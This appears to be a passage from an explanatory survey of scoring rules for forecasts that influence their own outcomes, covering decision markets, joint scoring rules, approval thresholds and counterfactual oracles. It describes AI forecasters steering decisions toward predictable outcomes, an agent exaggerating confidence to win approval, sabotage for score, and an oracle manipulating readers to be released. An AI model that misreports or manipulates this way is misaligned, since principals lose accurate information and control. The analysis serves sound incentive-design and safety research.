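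They prove that for any strictly proper rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response f for which p* is the only honest report but another report has a higher expected score. Suppose first that people follow the forecast completely, so that f(r) = r. Every report is then honest, and because G is strictly convex, some report has a higher expected score than p*. Now suppose that people follow the forecast almost completely, with a slight pull towards p*. Then p* is the only honest report. The higher-scoring report is now slightly wrong, but the penalty for that is smaller than the gain.

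This is not a rare case. For any smooth rule and response, a performatively optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r).

The left-hand side is the error in the forecast. On the right, f′ is the strength of the forecast's influence, G′ is how much the forecaster gains if the event becomes more likely, and G″ is how heavily the rule penalizes a misreport. The error is zero only if f′ or G′ is zero at the honest report. Under the quadratic rule, G′ is zero only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth response drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that f′ or G′ is zero at the honest report is zero.

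### How wrong the best-paid report can be

The same formula limits the error. Under the quadratic rule, G′/G″ is r − 1/2, so the error is at most half the strength of the influence. In the example, that limit is 0.2, and the report of 0 is wrong by exactly that amount. Under the logarithmic rule, the error is at most about 0.22 times the strength of the influence. The forecaster in the example would then announce 0.18, and the event would have a probability of 0.27.

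Weak influence therefore leads to small errors, but strong influence can too. Suppose that the honest report is 0.4 and the influence has a strength of 0.95, meaning that the probability moves by 0.95 times any change in the report. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster announces 0 and the probability falls to 0.02. Her forecast is off by only two percentage points, but she has nearly eliminated an event that would have had a 40% chance after an honest report. For straight-line responses under this rule, the largest possible error is 25 points, at a strength of 0.5. It shrinks as the strength rises from there toward 1, because the probability then ends up close to almost any forecast.

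Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear functions from the forecast to the resulting probabilities and found the highest-scoring report under the quadratic rule for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about as much as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, the error was equivalent to moving about ten points or more. The simulations show that large errors are possible, but not how often real forecasts would produce them, since real audiences may respond quite differently.

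With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as he likes by using the exponential rule from the section on testing payment rules, G(p) = (2/K)e^(Kp), with a large enough K. For this rule G′/G″ = 1/K, so a large K makes the loss from misreporting large relative to the gain from steering. In the example, when K = 10, the forecaster announces 0.40 and the probability becomes 0.36. When K = 40, she announces 0.35 and it becomes 0.34.

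However, this rule makes the stakes very uneven. With K = 10, it penalizes a given misreport 148 times as heavily when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. With K = 40, the ratio is 485 million. A principal cannot sensibly pay a human expert this way, and an AI system trained under the rule might learn almost nothing about the low-stakes probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

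With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The forecaster can misreport towards a distribution that would give her the same expected score if it were true, and people's response may move the real probabilities towards one that gives her a higher expected score. No rule can penalize all such misreports enough to prevent them. But the proof shows only a small error to be unavoidable. When the influence is weak, this error is a distance of about 0.013 times the strength of the influence, while the bound for the quadratic rule with three outcomes is 0.82 times the strength. There may be rules that do much better than the quadratic rule.

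Spreading the influence over many forecasters also helps. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price in a prediction market is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. Something similar happens if the principal announces the average of several forecasts and pays each forecaster by the quadratic rule. With two forecasters in the example, each reports 0.25 and the event has a probability of 0.30. With ten, each reports 0.321 and the probability is 0.329. However, the principal has to pay ten people, and the benefit disappears if all ten agree to report 0.

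### Does an audit solve the problem?

Chan seems to escape the impossibility result with the fixed salary and audit described earlier. His model starts from the probability p that the event would have without any announcement. Under *drift*, the announcement pulls the probability towards itself, as when a forecast of high inflation leads people to buy early:

f(r) = αr + (1 − α)p.

The running example has this form, with p = 1/3 and α = 0.4. Under *reversion*, a confident forecast pushes the probability towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because she seems certain to win:

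f(r) = ½w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(r − ½)².

Suppose the audit in the running example gives the forecaster an expected penalty of k(r − p)². Under the quadratic rule, she announces 0 without an audit, 0.278 when k = 1 and 0.321 when k = 5. As with gradual sabotage, no finite penalty makes her report fully honest. If she is paid a fixed salary instead, only the penalty depends on her report, so she reports p.

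This does not contradict the impossibility result, which covers strictly proper rules that base payment only on the report and the outcome. A fixed salary is not strictly proper. Boeken and colleagues, who prove a separate impossibility result, exclude constant payments because these are trivially proper whenever a correct forecast exists. Chan's audit also uses information about p that ordinary scoring rules don't use, and an auditor who could measure p reliably would have little need for the forecaster.

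Chan also uses a different standard of honesty, counting a forecast as honest if it equals p, the probability before the announcement. Under drift, p is also a fixed point, so the two standards coincide. Under reversion, they usually don't. If a candidate would have a 0.9 chance of winning without any forecast, the audit rewards an announcement of 0.9, but her chance then falls to 0.64. The audit would penalise the self-fulfilling forecast, 0.78. Chan's scheme may suit a researcher who wants to know what would have happened without the forecast, but it can mislead people who need to know what will happen after the announcement.

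### Paying for the gap between forecast and result

The principal could instead compare the forecast with what happens after people have heard it. Boeken and colleagues show how to do this when the same forecast applies to several similar, independent events. If there are n events and a share h of them happen, the principal charges the forecaster

(h − r)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck, so the charge averages (f(r) − r)². In the running example, the average charge is 0.04 for announcing 0 and zero for announcing 1/3. The method works with as few as two events, although luck then has a large effect on any single payment. It also works for any number of possible responses to the forecast, and the principal does not need to know f.

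Forecasters still gain from research under this charge. If a forecaster thinks that the whole group of events has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and cannot influence it, she expects to pay 0.16 for reporting 0.5. A study that tells her which is right would save her that amount. If she could influence the events, she could save just as much by fixing their probability at a level she knows. The charge therefore removes the reward for making events more predictable only when she already knows their probability.

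A principal who wants a forecast of a single election or bank failure cannot use this method, because he will see only one result. He may instead be able to ask for conditional forecasts or, as *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes, make forecasters compete.

### Choosing between several honest forecasts

Some events have more than one self-fulfilling forecast. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of r is

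f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest. The quadratic rule pays 0.91 on average for 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.76 for 0.6. No strictly proper rule can make 0.6 the best-paid honest forecast, because it lies between the other two and G is strictly convex.

A principal who required only honesty would have no reason to prefer a forecast of 0.1 to one of 0.9, though depositors would prefer 0.1. The quadratic rule is worse than choosing between them at random, because it gives the highest expected score for announcing that a run is certain. That announcement makes the probability of a run 0.946, and the expected score is also 0.946.

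The principal can do much better by rewarding the good outcome. These are the reports that earn the most under three rules. The exponential rule has K = 20 and uses the probability of *no* run, so that it pays more for honest forecasts of calm.

| Scoring rule | Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 100% | 95% |
| Quadratic, with a bonus of 1 if there is no run | 2% | 8% |
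| Exponential, favouring no run | 8% | 9% |

The bonus prevents the panic but leads the system to understate the risk. The exponential rule produces more accurate forecasts, but its penalties for misreporting are again very uneven. The penalty is about 22,000 times as large when the chance of avoiding a run is 0.75 as when it is 0.25.

Choosing forecasts for accuracy alone can also favor one that tells people little. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every accuracy check and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose that forecast probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all self-fulfilling. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 is honest, but people learn nothing that would help them plan. Announcing 0 or 1 would be just as honest and would tell them exactly what will happen. The incentive to make events predictable is therefore useful when the principal needs certainty and does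 not mind which outcome he gets.

A forecaster can also reach a fixed point without being rewarded for choosing a particular one. She can announce a forecast, see how often such events happen, and announce that frequency next time. If she started from 0 in the running example, she would next announce 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and approach 1/3. In the bank example, she would end up at 0.1 if she started below 0.6 and at 0.9 if she started above it, so her starting point would determine whether there is a panic.

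The same distinction matters in training an AI forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, training tends to lead to fixed points if it adjusts each forecast to fit the outcomes that followed and treats those outcomes as given. Training that instead tries different forecasts and keeps the ones with the highest total scores leads to performatively optimal reports. Developers can train for such reports by accident, for example if they choose between training methods by comparing the resulting scores.

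### Accuracy and the principal's preferences

The bonus for a good outcome protects the principal less well here than against sabotage. Under the quadratic rule, a bonus of 1 raises the limit on the forecaster's error from half the strength of her influence to the full strength. Suppose the event in the running example is the success of a new product, and customers are more likely to buy it if they expect it to succeed. With the bonus, the forecaster announces that success is certain, which raises its probability to 0.6, compared with 1/3 after an honest forecast. The company gains from the higher probability, but it is paying for advertising rather than a forecast, and it cannot use the announced figure to decide how many units to make.

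He should therefore decide what he needs the forecast for. If there is only one self-fulfilling forecast and people will rely on the number, he should put accuracy first and avoid a large bonus. If one self-fulfilling forecast is much worse than another, as in the bank example, he should accept a few points of error to avoid the worse one.

For repeated events, a scoring rule can combine the two aims by penalizing the gap between forecast and result and adding a very small bonus for the good outcome. If the bank example applied to many similar banks, a bonus of 0.01 times the share of banks that avoided a run would be enough for the forecaster to prefer calm to panic. She would announce a 9.5% risk of a run, and the true risk would be 9.8%.

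All these calculations assume that people always respond to a given forecast in the same way. If depositors learn that an announced risk of 2% usually means 8%, they will stop believing the announced figures, and f will change. A principal who expects to publish forecasts for years therefore has more reason to insist on accuracy than one who needs to calm a single panic.

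## Scoring forecasts that steer the principal's decision

A forecast often changes the event it predicts because the principal acts on the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 70% or less leads to a 90% chance of dying, and a higher forecast leads to a 20% chance, so no forecast can be correct. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster gets the highest expected score by announcing exactly 70%, which denies the patient extra care.

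The hospital can instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each treatment. A forecast of 90% without extra care and 20% with it is correct whichever the hospital chooses. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditioning on an action guarantees a correct forecast only if the forecast affects the outcome through that action alone. If nurses who read the forecast also watched the patient more closely, the forecast would again change the event it predicts.

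A correct forecast now exists, but the forecaster may not want to give it. If she is honest, the hospital provides extra care and she expects a score of 0.84. If she instead claims that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95%, the hospital withholds it. Her forecast of 90% without extra care is then correct, and she expects a score of 0.91. The hospital never finds out that her forecast for extra care was false, because it never provides that care.

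### Why symmetric rules fail

A principal who follows the *max rule* takes whichever action has the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts under the max rule, even if the principal only needs to learn the truth about the action he takes. In their example, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest expert expects a score of −0.69. If she reports 0.2 for the first action, the principal takes the second, and her expected score rises to −0.56.

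Suppose there are two outcomes, success and failure. An expert can get any action chosen by understating the other actions' chances of success, and she then earns G(p), where p is the chosen action's true chance of success. She will pick the action with the highest G(p). For this always to be the action with the highest p, G must increase over the whole range from 0 to 1. A symmetric rule cannot meet this condition because G(p) = G(1 − p).

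A rule that favours success works for a single expert. Othman and Sandholm's solution has the expected-score function G(p) = p², as in the aligned quadratic rule. If the hospital applied it to the patient's chance of survival, the forecaster would expect a score of 0.64 for an honest report and 0.01 for a report that got care withheld. Chen and Kash extend the solution to any number of outcomes by replacing the chance of success with the principal's expected utility. The same payment rule can therefore avoid rewarding a forecaster either for sabotaging a project or for recommending the wrong one.

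### Two developers for hire

The solution fails when several experts share a market. Hanson proposed the *decision market*, in which the principal runs a separate market for each action, takes the action with the best price, and cancels all bets on the others. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues consider a manager who must hire one of two developers. Market prices imply a 60% chance that developer A would finish on time and an 80% chance that developer B would. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% for A and 80% for B.

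Suppose both markets use the quadratic rule with payments multiplied by $1,000. If the expert honestly raises A's price to 0.70, the manager still hires B, cancels her bet and pays her nothing. If she also lowers B's price to 0.69, he hires A. He then cancels her misleading bet on B, and her bet on A earns her $10 on average. If on-time delivery is worth $100,000 to the manager, hiring A instead of B costs him $10,000 on average.

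The aligned quadratic rule does not help in a market, because its bonus cancels out. The expert expects to earn the squared distance between her belief and the old price, but only if the manager takes the action she bet on. She therefore wants the manager to choose the developer whose old price is further from her belief, even if he is the worse developer. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule removes this problem from a decision market that uses the max rule.

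The expert runs a risk if she trades early. Someone else could expect to earn $12.10 by raising B's price back to 0.80, and the expert would lose the same amount when the manager hired B. She therefore does best to lower B's price just before the markets close.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the manager choose by lottery. Every developer must have some chance of being hired. If the manager hires developer a with probability d_a, he divides the ordinary score for that developer's forecast by d_a. The expert's expected payment is then

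Σ_a d_a × (1/d_a) × (expected score for a) = Σ_a (expected score for a).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them.

Suppose the manager hires the favourite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time, and multiplies the scores for the other developer by 20. If the expert raises A's price from 0.60 to 0.70 and the manager hires A, she wins $1,400 if A finishes on time and loses $2,600 otherwise. She believes A has a 70% chance of finishing on time, so she expects to make $200 if A is hired. Since she has a 5% chance of being scored on A, her overall expected profit is $10. It would still be $10 if A were the favourite. Lowering B's price to 0.69 now costs her $12.10 on average, with no offsetting gain.

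Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can strictly reward honesty about every action if the manager's lottery leaves out an action. Two experts who disagree only about an action the manager never takes expect the same payment for the same report, so they cannot both strictly prefer to report their own beliefs.

To get honest forecasts, the manager must keep more money in reserve and sometimes hire the wrong developer. These figures assume that both markets open at 0.5 and close at 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B.

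| Chance of hiring A | Multiplier for A's scores | Most the manager could owe | Average cost of sometimes hiring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 1% | 100 | $25,000 | $100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $250,000 | $10 |

The lottery does not change what the manager expects to pay the experts, so he should give the best developer as much of the probability as his reserve allows. With $5,000, he can reduce every other developer's chance to 5%. The best developer then has a 95% chance if there are two developers, but only 55% if there are ten. With ten developers, a $25,000 reserve raises the best one's chance to 91%.

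A risk-neutral third party could hold the reserve instead of whoever runs the market. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that transfers the risk this way. Traders in this market buy and sell shares instead of receiving scores. Their expected payoffs are the same as in the scoring-rule version, though their actual payoffs can differ. The traders still face their own risk, and an employee who would happily bet $130 on her opinion of a developer may not want to bet $2,600.

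For a single expert, a different lottery avoids the large multipliers. In an example from Chen and Kash, the principal chooses each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. If R is the sum of the forecasts and Q is the sum of their squares, the expert receives 2R − Q if the chosen action succeeds and −Q if it fails. With forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8, she receives 1.87 or −1.13, and with two developers she cannot win or lose more than 2. But the manager hires the worse developer 47% of the time, at an average cost of about $4,700. The method also relies on the expert's own report to set the lottery's probabilities, which a later trader could change in a market.

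Both lotteries work only if the principal honors the draw. If it picks a developer whom everyone expects to fail, the manager will want to draw again, and experts who foresee this will go back to understating developers' chances. *Joint Scoring Rules* raises this objection and adds that people often do not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. A manager can deal with the second problem by drawing a ball from an urn in public, but the temptation to redraw is harder to solve when one of the actions could kill someone.

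If the principal makes the same kind of decision many times, he does not need a lottery. He can charge the forecaster for the gap between her forecast for each treatment and the share of patients who died after receiving it, with the correction for luck described in the previous section. Boeken and colleagues show that this charge is smallest when her forecasts are correct for the treatments the hospital uses. The forecaster who causes care to be withheld gains nothing, because the charge is zero for both her and an honest colleague. The charge also gives her no reason to prefer the better treatment, so the hospital would have to add a small payment for each survivor.

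### Paying in line with the principal's utility

A principal who can assign a utility to each outcome can have a single expert recommend an action and pay her according to how well it turns out. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project, at a price that does not depend on which action she recommends. They also show that no such rule can reward her for forecasting anything about the outcome beyond its expected utility. An expert who owns a share in the project wants the manager to hire whoever is most likely to finish it, whereas the expert in the decision market wanted him to hire developer A because she had bet on A.

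Any payment for details that do not affect expected utility draws the expert towards actions whose details are easy to predict, which could change her recommendation. Suppose the best action leads to ten outcomes with equal probability and another action leads to certain disaster. If the principal pays for the full forecast by the quadratic rule, an honest expert expects a payment of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the disastrous one.

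Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the principal can also safely pay for a forecast of something he will learn before making his decision. Suppose the manager will learn, before he hires anyone, whether the client wants a mobile version of the product. The expert can recommend A if the client does and B if not, and forecast how likely the client is to want one. The manager can score this forecast by the quadratic rule, because no recommendation affects what the client wants.

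With several experts, a modified version of the same characterisation holds, and the mechanism must not let anyone sell shares short. A short seller profits when the project goes badly, so she would recommend the wrong action. An ordinary market scoring rule violates this condition because it lets traders bet on failure.

Boeken and colleagues found a way to get a full forecast of the chosen action as well. They pay the expert the principal's utility from the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a small reward for accuracy:

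utility + Δ × (strictly proper score between 0 and 1).

This works if the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The expert then loses more than Δ in utility by steering him to a worse action, and she can gain at most Δ in accuracy.

Suppose the manager values a cancelled project at 0, a late one at 0.5 and an on-time one at 1. A bold developer has a 52% chance of finishing on time and will otherwise have to cancel, while a steady developer is certain to finish late. Their expected utilities are 0.52 and 0.50, a gap of 0.02. With the three-outcome quadratic rule rescaled to run from 0 to 1, honest forecasts earn an average accuracy score of 0.75 for the bold developer and 1 for the steady one.

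If Δ is 0.01, the expert expects 0.528 for recommending the bold developer and 0.510 for the steady one. But if the manager wrongly believes the gap is at least 0.1 and sets Δ to 0.1, the expert expects 0.595 for the bold developer and 0.600 for the steady one, so she recommends the steady one. A mistake like this can never lower the manager's utility by more than Δ, because the expert gives up a better action only if her reward for accuracy makes up for the lost utility, and that reward is at most Δ in total.

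The manager can therefore use the rule without being sure of the gap, as long as he keeps Δ small. But a small Δ gives the expert little reason to get the details right. If he pays her $1,000 for each unit of the combined score and sets Δ to 0.01, her reward for accuracy is at most $10, and putting ten percentage points on the wrong outcome costs her ten cents. With only two outcomes and the quadratic rule, he needs no gap and can set Δ as high as 1. The utility payment then works like the bonus for success that removes the incentive for sabotage.

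### An expert with a stake in the decision

The experts so far have cared about the decision only because it affects their scores. Boutilier studies an expert who wants a particular decision for its own sake, like the weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. Her case is simpler in that the mayor can score her forecast whichever venue he picks, because his choice doesn't affect the weather.

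Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony indoors if the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. He pays the forecaster her quadratic score times $1,000, and her relative gives her $100 if he books the hall. If she believes the chance is 40%, she can report just over 50%, which costs her about $10 in expected score and earns her $100. She will mislead the mayor whenever she thinks the chance of rain is between about 18% and 50%.

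Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*, which the principal designs so that his payment and the expert's private benefit add up to a proper score. The mayor could pay the forecaster an extra $100 whenever he chooses the park. She then gets $100 with either venue, so only the accuracy of her forecast affects what she earns. He could instead deduct $100 whenever he books the hall, which would cost him less, but she might then refuse to forecast, hoping that he would book the hall anyway. Boutilier works out which compensation rules pay an expert enough to take part. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide, as long as she can check afterwards which venue he chose.

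The mayor may know only that the expert's benefit is between $50 and $150. If he compensates her for $100, the compensation may be up to $50 too high or too low. She may then misreport if she believes the chance of rain is within 22 percentage points of the threshold. Boutilier proves limits on the expert's gain from lying, the size of the lie and the principal's loss. These limits depend on how uncertain the principal is about the expert's stake and how sharply the payment rule curves. If the mayor multiplies the quadratic score by $20,000 instead of $1,000, the expert misreports only if she believes the chance of rain is within five points of the threshold. He then picks the wrong venue only when the two are almost equally good. If each point from the threshold makes a $20 difference to him, he loses at most $100.

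A payment scale of $20,000 is far too large for a loss of that size, but the mayor needs the extra curvature only where it might change his decision. Boutilier suggests designing the rule around the decision boundaries. If the expected-score function curves as sharply as before between 40% and 60% and is straight outside that range, the forecaster still misreports only within five points of the threshold. The difference between the highest and lowest possible payments falls from $20,000 to $4,000. The forecaster is no longer rewarded for distinguishing a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but the mayor doesn't need that distinction to choose a venue.

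In a market, each trader may have a different stake. Boutilier finds that the principal may have to compensate each trader more than it would a single expert to get them to take part.

### Setting a threshold for approval

In many organisations, the expert who asks for permission to do something also reports how likely it is to succeed. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies this case, and one of its two applications is an AI agent that reports its confidence before it acts. The principal cannot compensate the agent for its interest in the decision or change the scoring rule, and can choose only which reports to approve.

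Suppose a successful action is worth 2 to the principal, a failed one is worth −3, and a refusal is worth 0. The principal then breaks even on approving an action when its chance of success is 0.6. The agent's expected-score function is r², so reporting r when it believes p lowers its expected score by (r − p)². Approval is worth 0.04 to the agent.

If the principal approves every report of at least 0.6, an agent that believes 0.45 will report 0.6. The lie costs it 0.0225 and wins it 0.04. Every agent with a belief above 0.4 gets approval in this way. The principal should therefore set a higher threshold, r₀, at which an agent with a belief of exactly 0.6 would lose as much by exaggerating as it gains from approval:

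(r₀ − 0.6)² = 0.04, so r₀ = 0.8.

An agent that believes 0.55 would now have to exaggerate by 0.25, which would lower its expected score by 0.0625, so it reports honestly and accepts a refusal. An agent that believes 0.7 reports 0.8, which lowers its expected score by 0.01, and gets approval. The principal approves exactly the actions he would approve if he knew the agents' beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a threshold works for every strictly proper score, however common good and bad actions are, as long as the agents do not value approval too highly.

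The principal makes the right decisions but loses information. Every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8, so he cannot tell a marginal action from a fairly safe one. Anyone who read the reports as the agents' true beliefs would also conclude that the agents are overconfident. If the principal could charge an agent 0.04 for each approval, which amounts to Boutilier's compensation, the agents would report honestly and he could lower the threshold to 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this would make the reports honest but would not improve his decisions.

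The principal can also approve exactly the right actions without a sharp cutoff, if the probability of approval rises steadily from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at a report of 0.8. If it rises more gradually, from 0 at 0.6 to 1 at 0.8, the screening is less precise. An agent whose belief is 0.58 then reports 0.68 and has a 40% chance of approval, while one whose belief is 0.62 reports 0.72 and has only a 60% chance. When the permitted slope is slightly too shallow, the loss is small, because it grows with the cube of the shortfall.

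The method requires the principal to know how much approval is worth to the agent. If approval is worth 0.09 instead of 0.04, a threshold of 0.8 lets through every agent with a belief above 0.5. If it is worth only 0.01, agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7 will not exaggerate enough to reach the threshold, and the principal turns down actions he should have approved. If it is worth more than 0.16, no threshold works, because an agent with a belief slightly below 0.6 will claim to be certain to get approval. The model also assumes that the principal can score every report, but he may never find out whether an action he refused would have succeeded.

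### Making forecasters compete

Paying by utility, compensating an expert and setting a threshold all require the principal to know what the outcomes or decisions are worth to someone. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, removes this requirement by having at least two forecasters compete. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others, plus a constant if the principal wants to pay them something. Without the constant, the payments always add up to zero.

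In the hospital example, getting care withheld raises the score for a correct forecast from 0.84 to 0.91. But it does this for every forecaster, so nobody gains an advantage over her rivals. The principal also has to consider only the most favourable forecast he has received for each action, then pick the action whose forecast is best.

Suppose two forecasters both say that the patient has a 10% chance of survival without extra care and a 5% chance with it. The hospital withholds care, and both receive zero. If one of them changes her forecast for survival with care to the true 80%, the hospital provides care, and she beats her rival by 0.75², or 0.56. Each forecaster therefore has an incentive to stop lying. A forecaster also loses by exaggerating. If she claims a 90% chance of survival without care, the hospital withholds it, and a rival who honestly forecast 10% beats her by 0.64.

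An equilibrium is a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only her own reports. Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters and any symmetric strictly proper score, the principal takes the action he truly prefers in every equilibrium, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this, so a principal is unlikely to end up with one that does by accident.

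With two forecasters, the principal can use the average of their forecasts instead of the more favourable one. With three, averaging can fail. Suppose that the true chances are 0.7 for developer A and 0.8 for B, but all three forecasters report 0.7 for A and 0 for B. Even if one of them changes her reports to 0 for A and 1 for B, the averages are 0.47 and 0.33, and the manager still hires A. No forecaster can get B hired by changing her reports alone. If there were only two forecasters, one could report 0 for A and 0.8 for B. The averages would then be 0.35 and 0.40, the manager would hire B, and that forecaster would outscore the other by 0.64.

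The principal can also search a long list of actions by splitting it in half, asking for forecasts of what would happen if he chose from each half, keeping the better half and repeating. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons. Hudson shows that one comparison is enough if the principal first asks a forecaster which action the principal will take, then compares that action with all the others together.

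Forecasts for actions the principal does not take are less reliable, because nobody scores them. He can make these forecasts honest by choosing at random, as in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, but he can now randomize only among actions he would be willing to take. The hospital would not have to risk choosing a treatment that every forecaster expects to be fatal.

Forecasters with equally good information can expect to earn nothing from the competition, so the principal has to pay them a fixed fee to take part. They still have a reason to do research. Suppose a study would move a forecaster's belief from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9. If two forecasters both run it, neither beats the other, but one who skipped it while the other ran it would expect to lose 0.16. Both therefore have a reason to run the study, and the principal ends up paying for it twice.

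#### When forecasters know different things

Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, the problem of the two developers can return, because a forecaster who knows more than her rival about the worse developer can gain by getting him hired. Suppose both forecasters know that B has a 0.80 chance of finishing on time. The first also knows that A's chance is 0.75, while the second thinks it is 0.60 and says so. If the first forecaster is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she reports 0.81 for A, the manager hires A. Her forecast is then off by 0.06 and her rival's by 0.15, so she expects to win 0.15² − 0.06², or about 0.019.

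Averaging the forecasts would make this easier. She could report A honestly and falsely report B's chance as 0.50. The averages would be 0.675 for A and 0.65 for B, and she would expect to win 0.0225 without anyone being able to check her false forecast.

*Joint Scoring Rules* identifies differences in information as an open theoretical problem and tests the method in a simulation. The simulated principal chooses among eight actions with eight possible outcomes, in situations described by eight variables. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities, and another model learns to forecast them. The principal is more likely to choose actions with higher forecast utility, and the training deliberately lets the model learn how its forecasts affect that choice.

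A model that Hudson trained on its own score became the most accurate at forecasting the action the principal took, because it steered him to predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. Models trained in competition improved on both measures, and his utility kept rising, whether they competed against an identical copy or against a version with some connections randomly switched off, which gave slightly different forecasts.

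In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer the decision. Competition between the slightly different versions removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training in which forecasts could no longer affect the decision. The results barely changed when the experiment used the quadratic rule, averaged forecasts or more than two competitors.

The experiment supports using the method to train one model against itself, which is Hudson's main purpose. It is weaker evidence that the method works for experts with separate sources of information, because two versions of the same model differ by random noise. The forecaster in the developer example knew something her rival did not, and knew she had the advantage.

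#### Forecasters who can also act

A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a post about the method on the forum LessWrong, also asked whether competing forecasters would try to make the world harder to predict. The reply was that this would hurt all of them equally and so cancel out, just as making the world more predictable would help them all equally. In a further comment, someone pointed out that forecasters who can influence the world as well as predict it would have another incentive.

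Such a forecaster can gain by making her rival wrong. Suppose that developer B has a 0.8 chance of finishing on time, and that one of the two forecasters can make him late. If both have reported 0.8, she gains nothing by delaying him, because their scores fall together. But if she plans the delay in advance, she can report 0. The manager relies on the more favourable forecast and hires B, and she delays him. She then scores 1.00 and her rival scores 0.36, so she gains the difference of 0.64. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, without a rival, the same plan would have raised her expected score by only 0.16, from 0.84 to 1.00.

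Competition has made the sabotage four times as profitable. A bonus inside the scoring rule would cancel out, as in a market, so the manager would have to pay it to each forecaster separately. But he sees both forecasts before he hires anyone, and can ask the forecaster who reported 0 why she is so sure.

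## Paying only on results the forecaster could not have changed

The forecaster profits by making developer B late because her payment depends on when B finishes. If the manager paid her based on something she could not affect, she would gain nothing by interfering with B's work.

Suppose the forecaster's payment depends only on her report and some quantity Z, whose distribution q is the same whatever she reports or does. Her expected payment for reporting r is then S(r; q). Under any proper rule, she does best by reporting q, and no action can raise her expected payment. This is the *independence principle*. With it, the principal arranges what McCarthy assumed about the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the idea as a causal diagram, in which a forecaster has no incentive to influence the actual world if its state does not affect her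 reward.

The principle does not conflict with the proof that no strictly proper rule is neutral, because that proof applies only when the forecaster can change the event she is paid on. Here she still gains from research, because a study can change what she believes about Z, but not from sabotage, because no action can change Z itself. The difficulty is finding a quantity that she cannot change but that lets the principal learn what he wants to know.

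### Sealed reports

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, found such a quantity for forecasts that change the event when people read them. They had in mind a powerful AI system that can only answer questions, but might use its answers to talk people into releasing it. Their design, the *counterfactual oracle*, works like this:

1. The forecaster submits a report.
2. A random draw decides whether to seal it.
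3. If the draw does not seal the report, people read it and the forecaster receives nothing for it.
4. If the draw seals it, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the forecaster by a proper scoring rule.

The forecaster earns money only when nobody reads her report, and in those rounds the report cannot affect the event. She therefore does best by reporting p₀, the probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. A manipulative report earns nothing in any round where it could manipulate someone, so the report can be as long as the principal likes.

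If the principal seals a share s of reports and divides the scores by s, the expected payment is s × S(r; p₀)/s, the same as if he paid for every report. Suppose he seals 2% of reports and multiplies the scores by 50. When p₀ is 0.7, these are the payments to a forecaster who reports 0.7 under the quadratic rule multiplied by $1,000.

| | Pays for every report | Seals 2% and multiplies by 50 |
|---|---|---|
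| Payment if the event happens | $910 | $45,500, if sealed |
| Payment if it does not | $510 | $25,500, if sealed |
| Expected payment | $790 | $790 |
| Standard deviation of the payment | $183 | $5,680 |
| Most he could owe for one report | $1,000 | $50,000 |

The forecaster's expected gain from honesty and research is unchanged, but if she submits a hundred reports in a year, she has a 13% chance of earning nothing. The principal can make her income steadier by paying $750 for every report and, in sealed rounds, adding 50 times the difference between her score and $750. The standard deviation falls to about $1,330, but she could lose nearly $37,000 on a single confident mistake.

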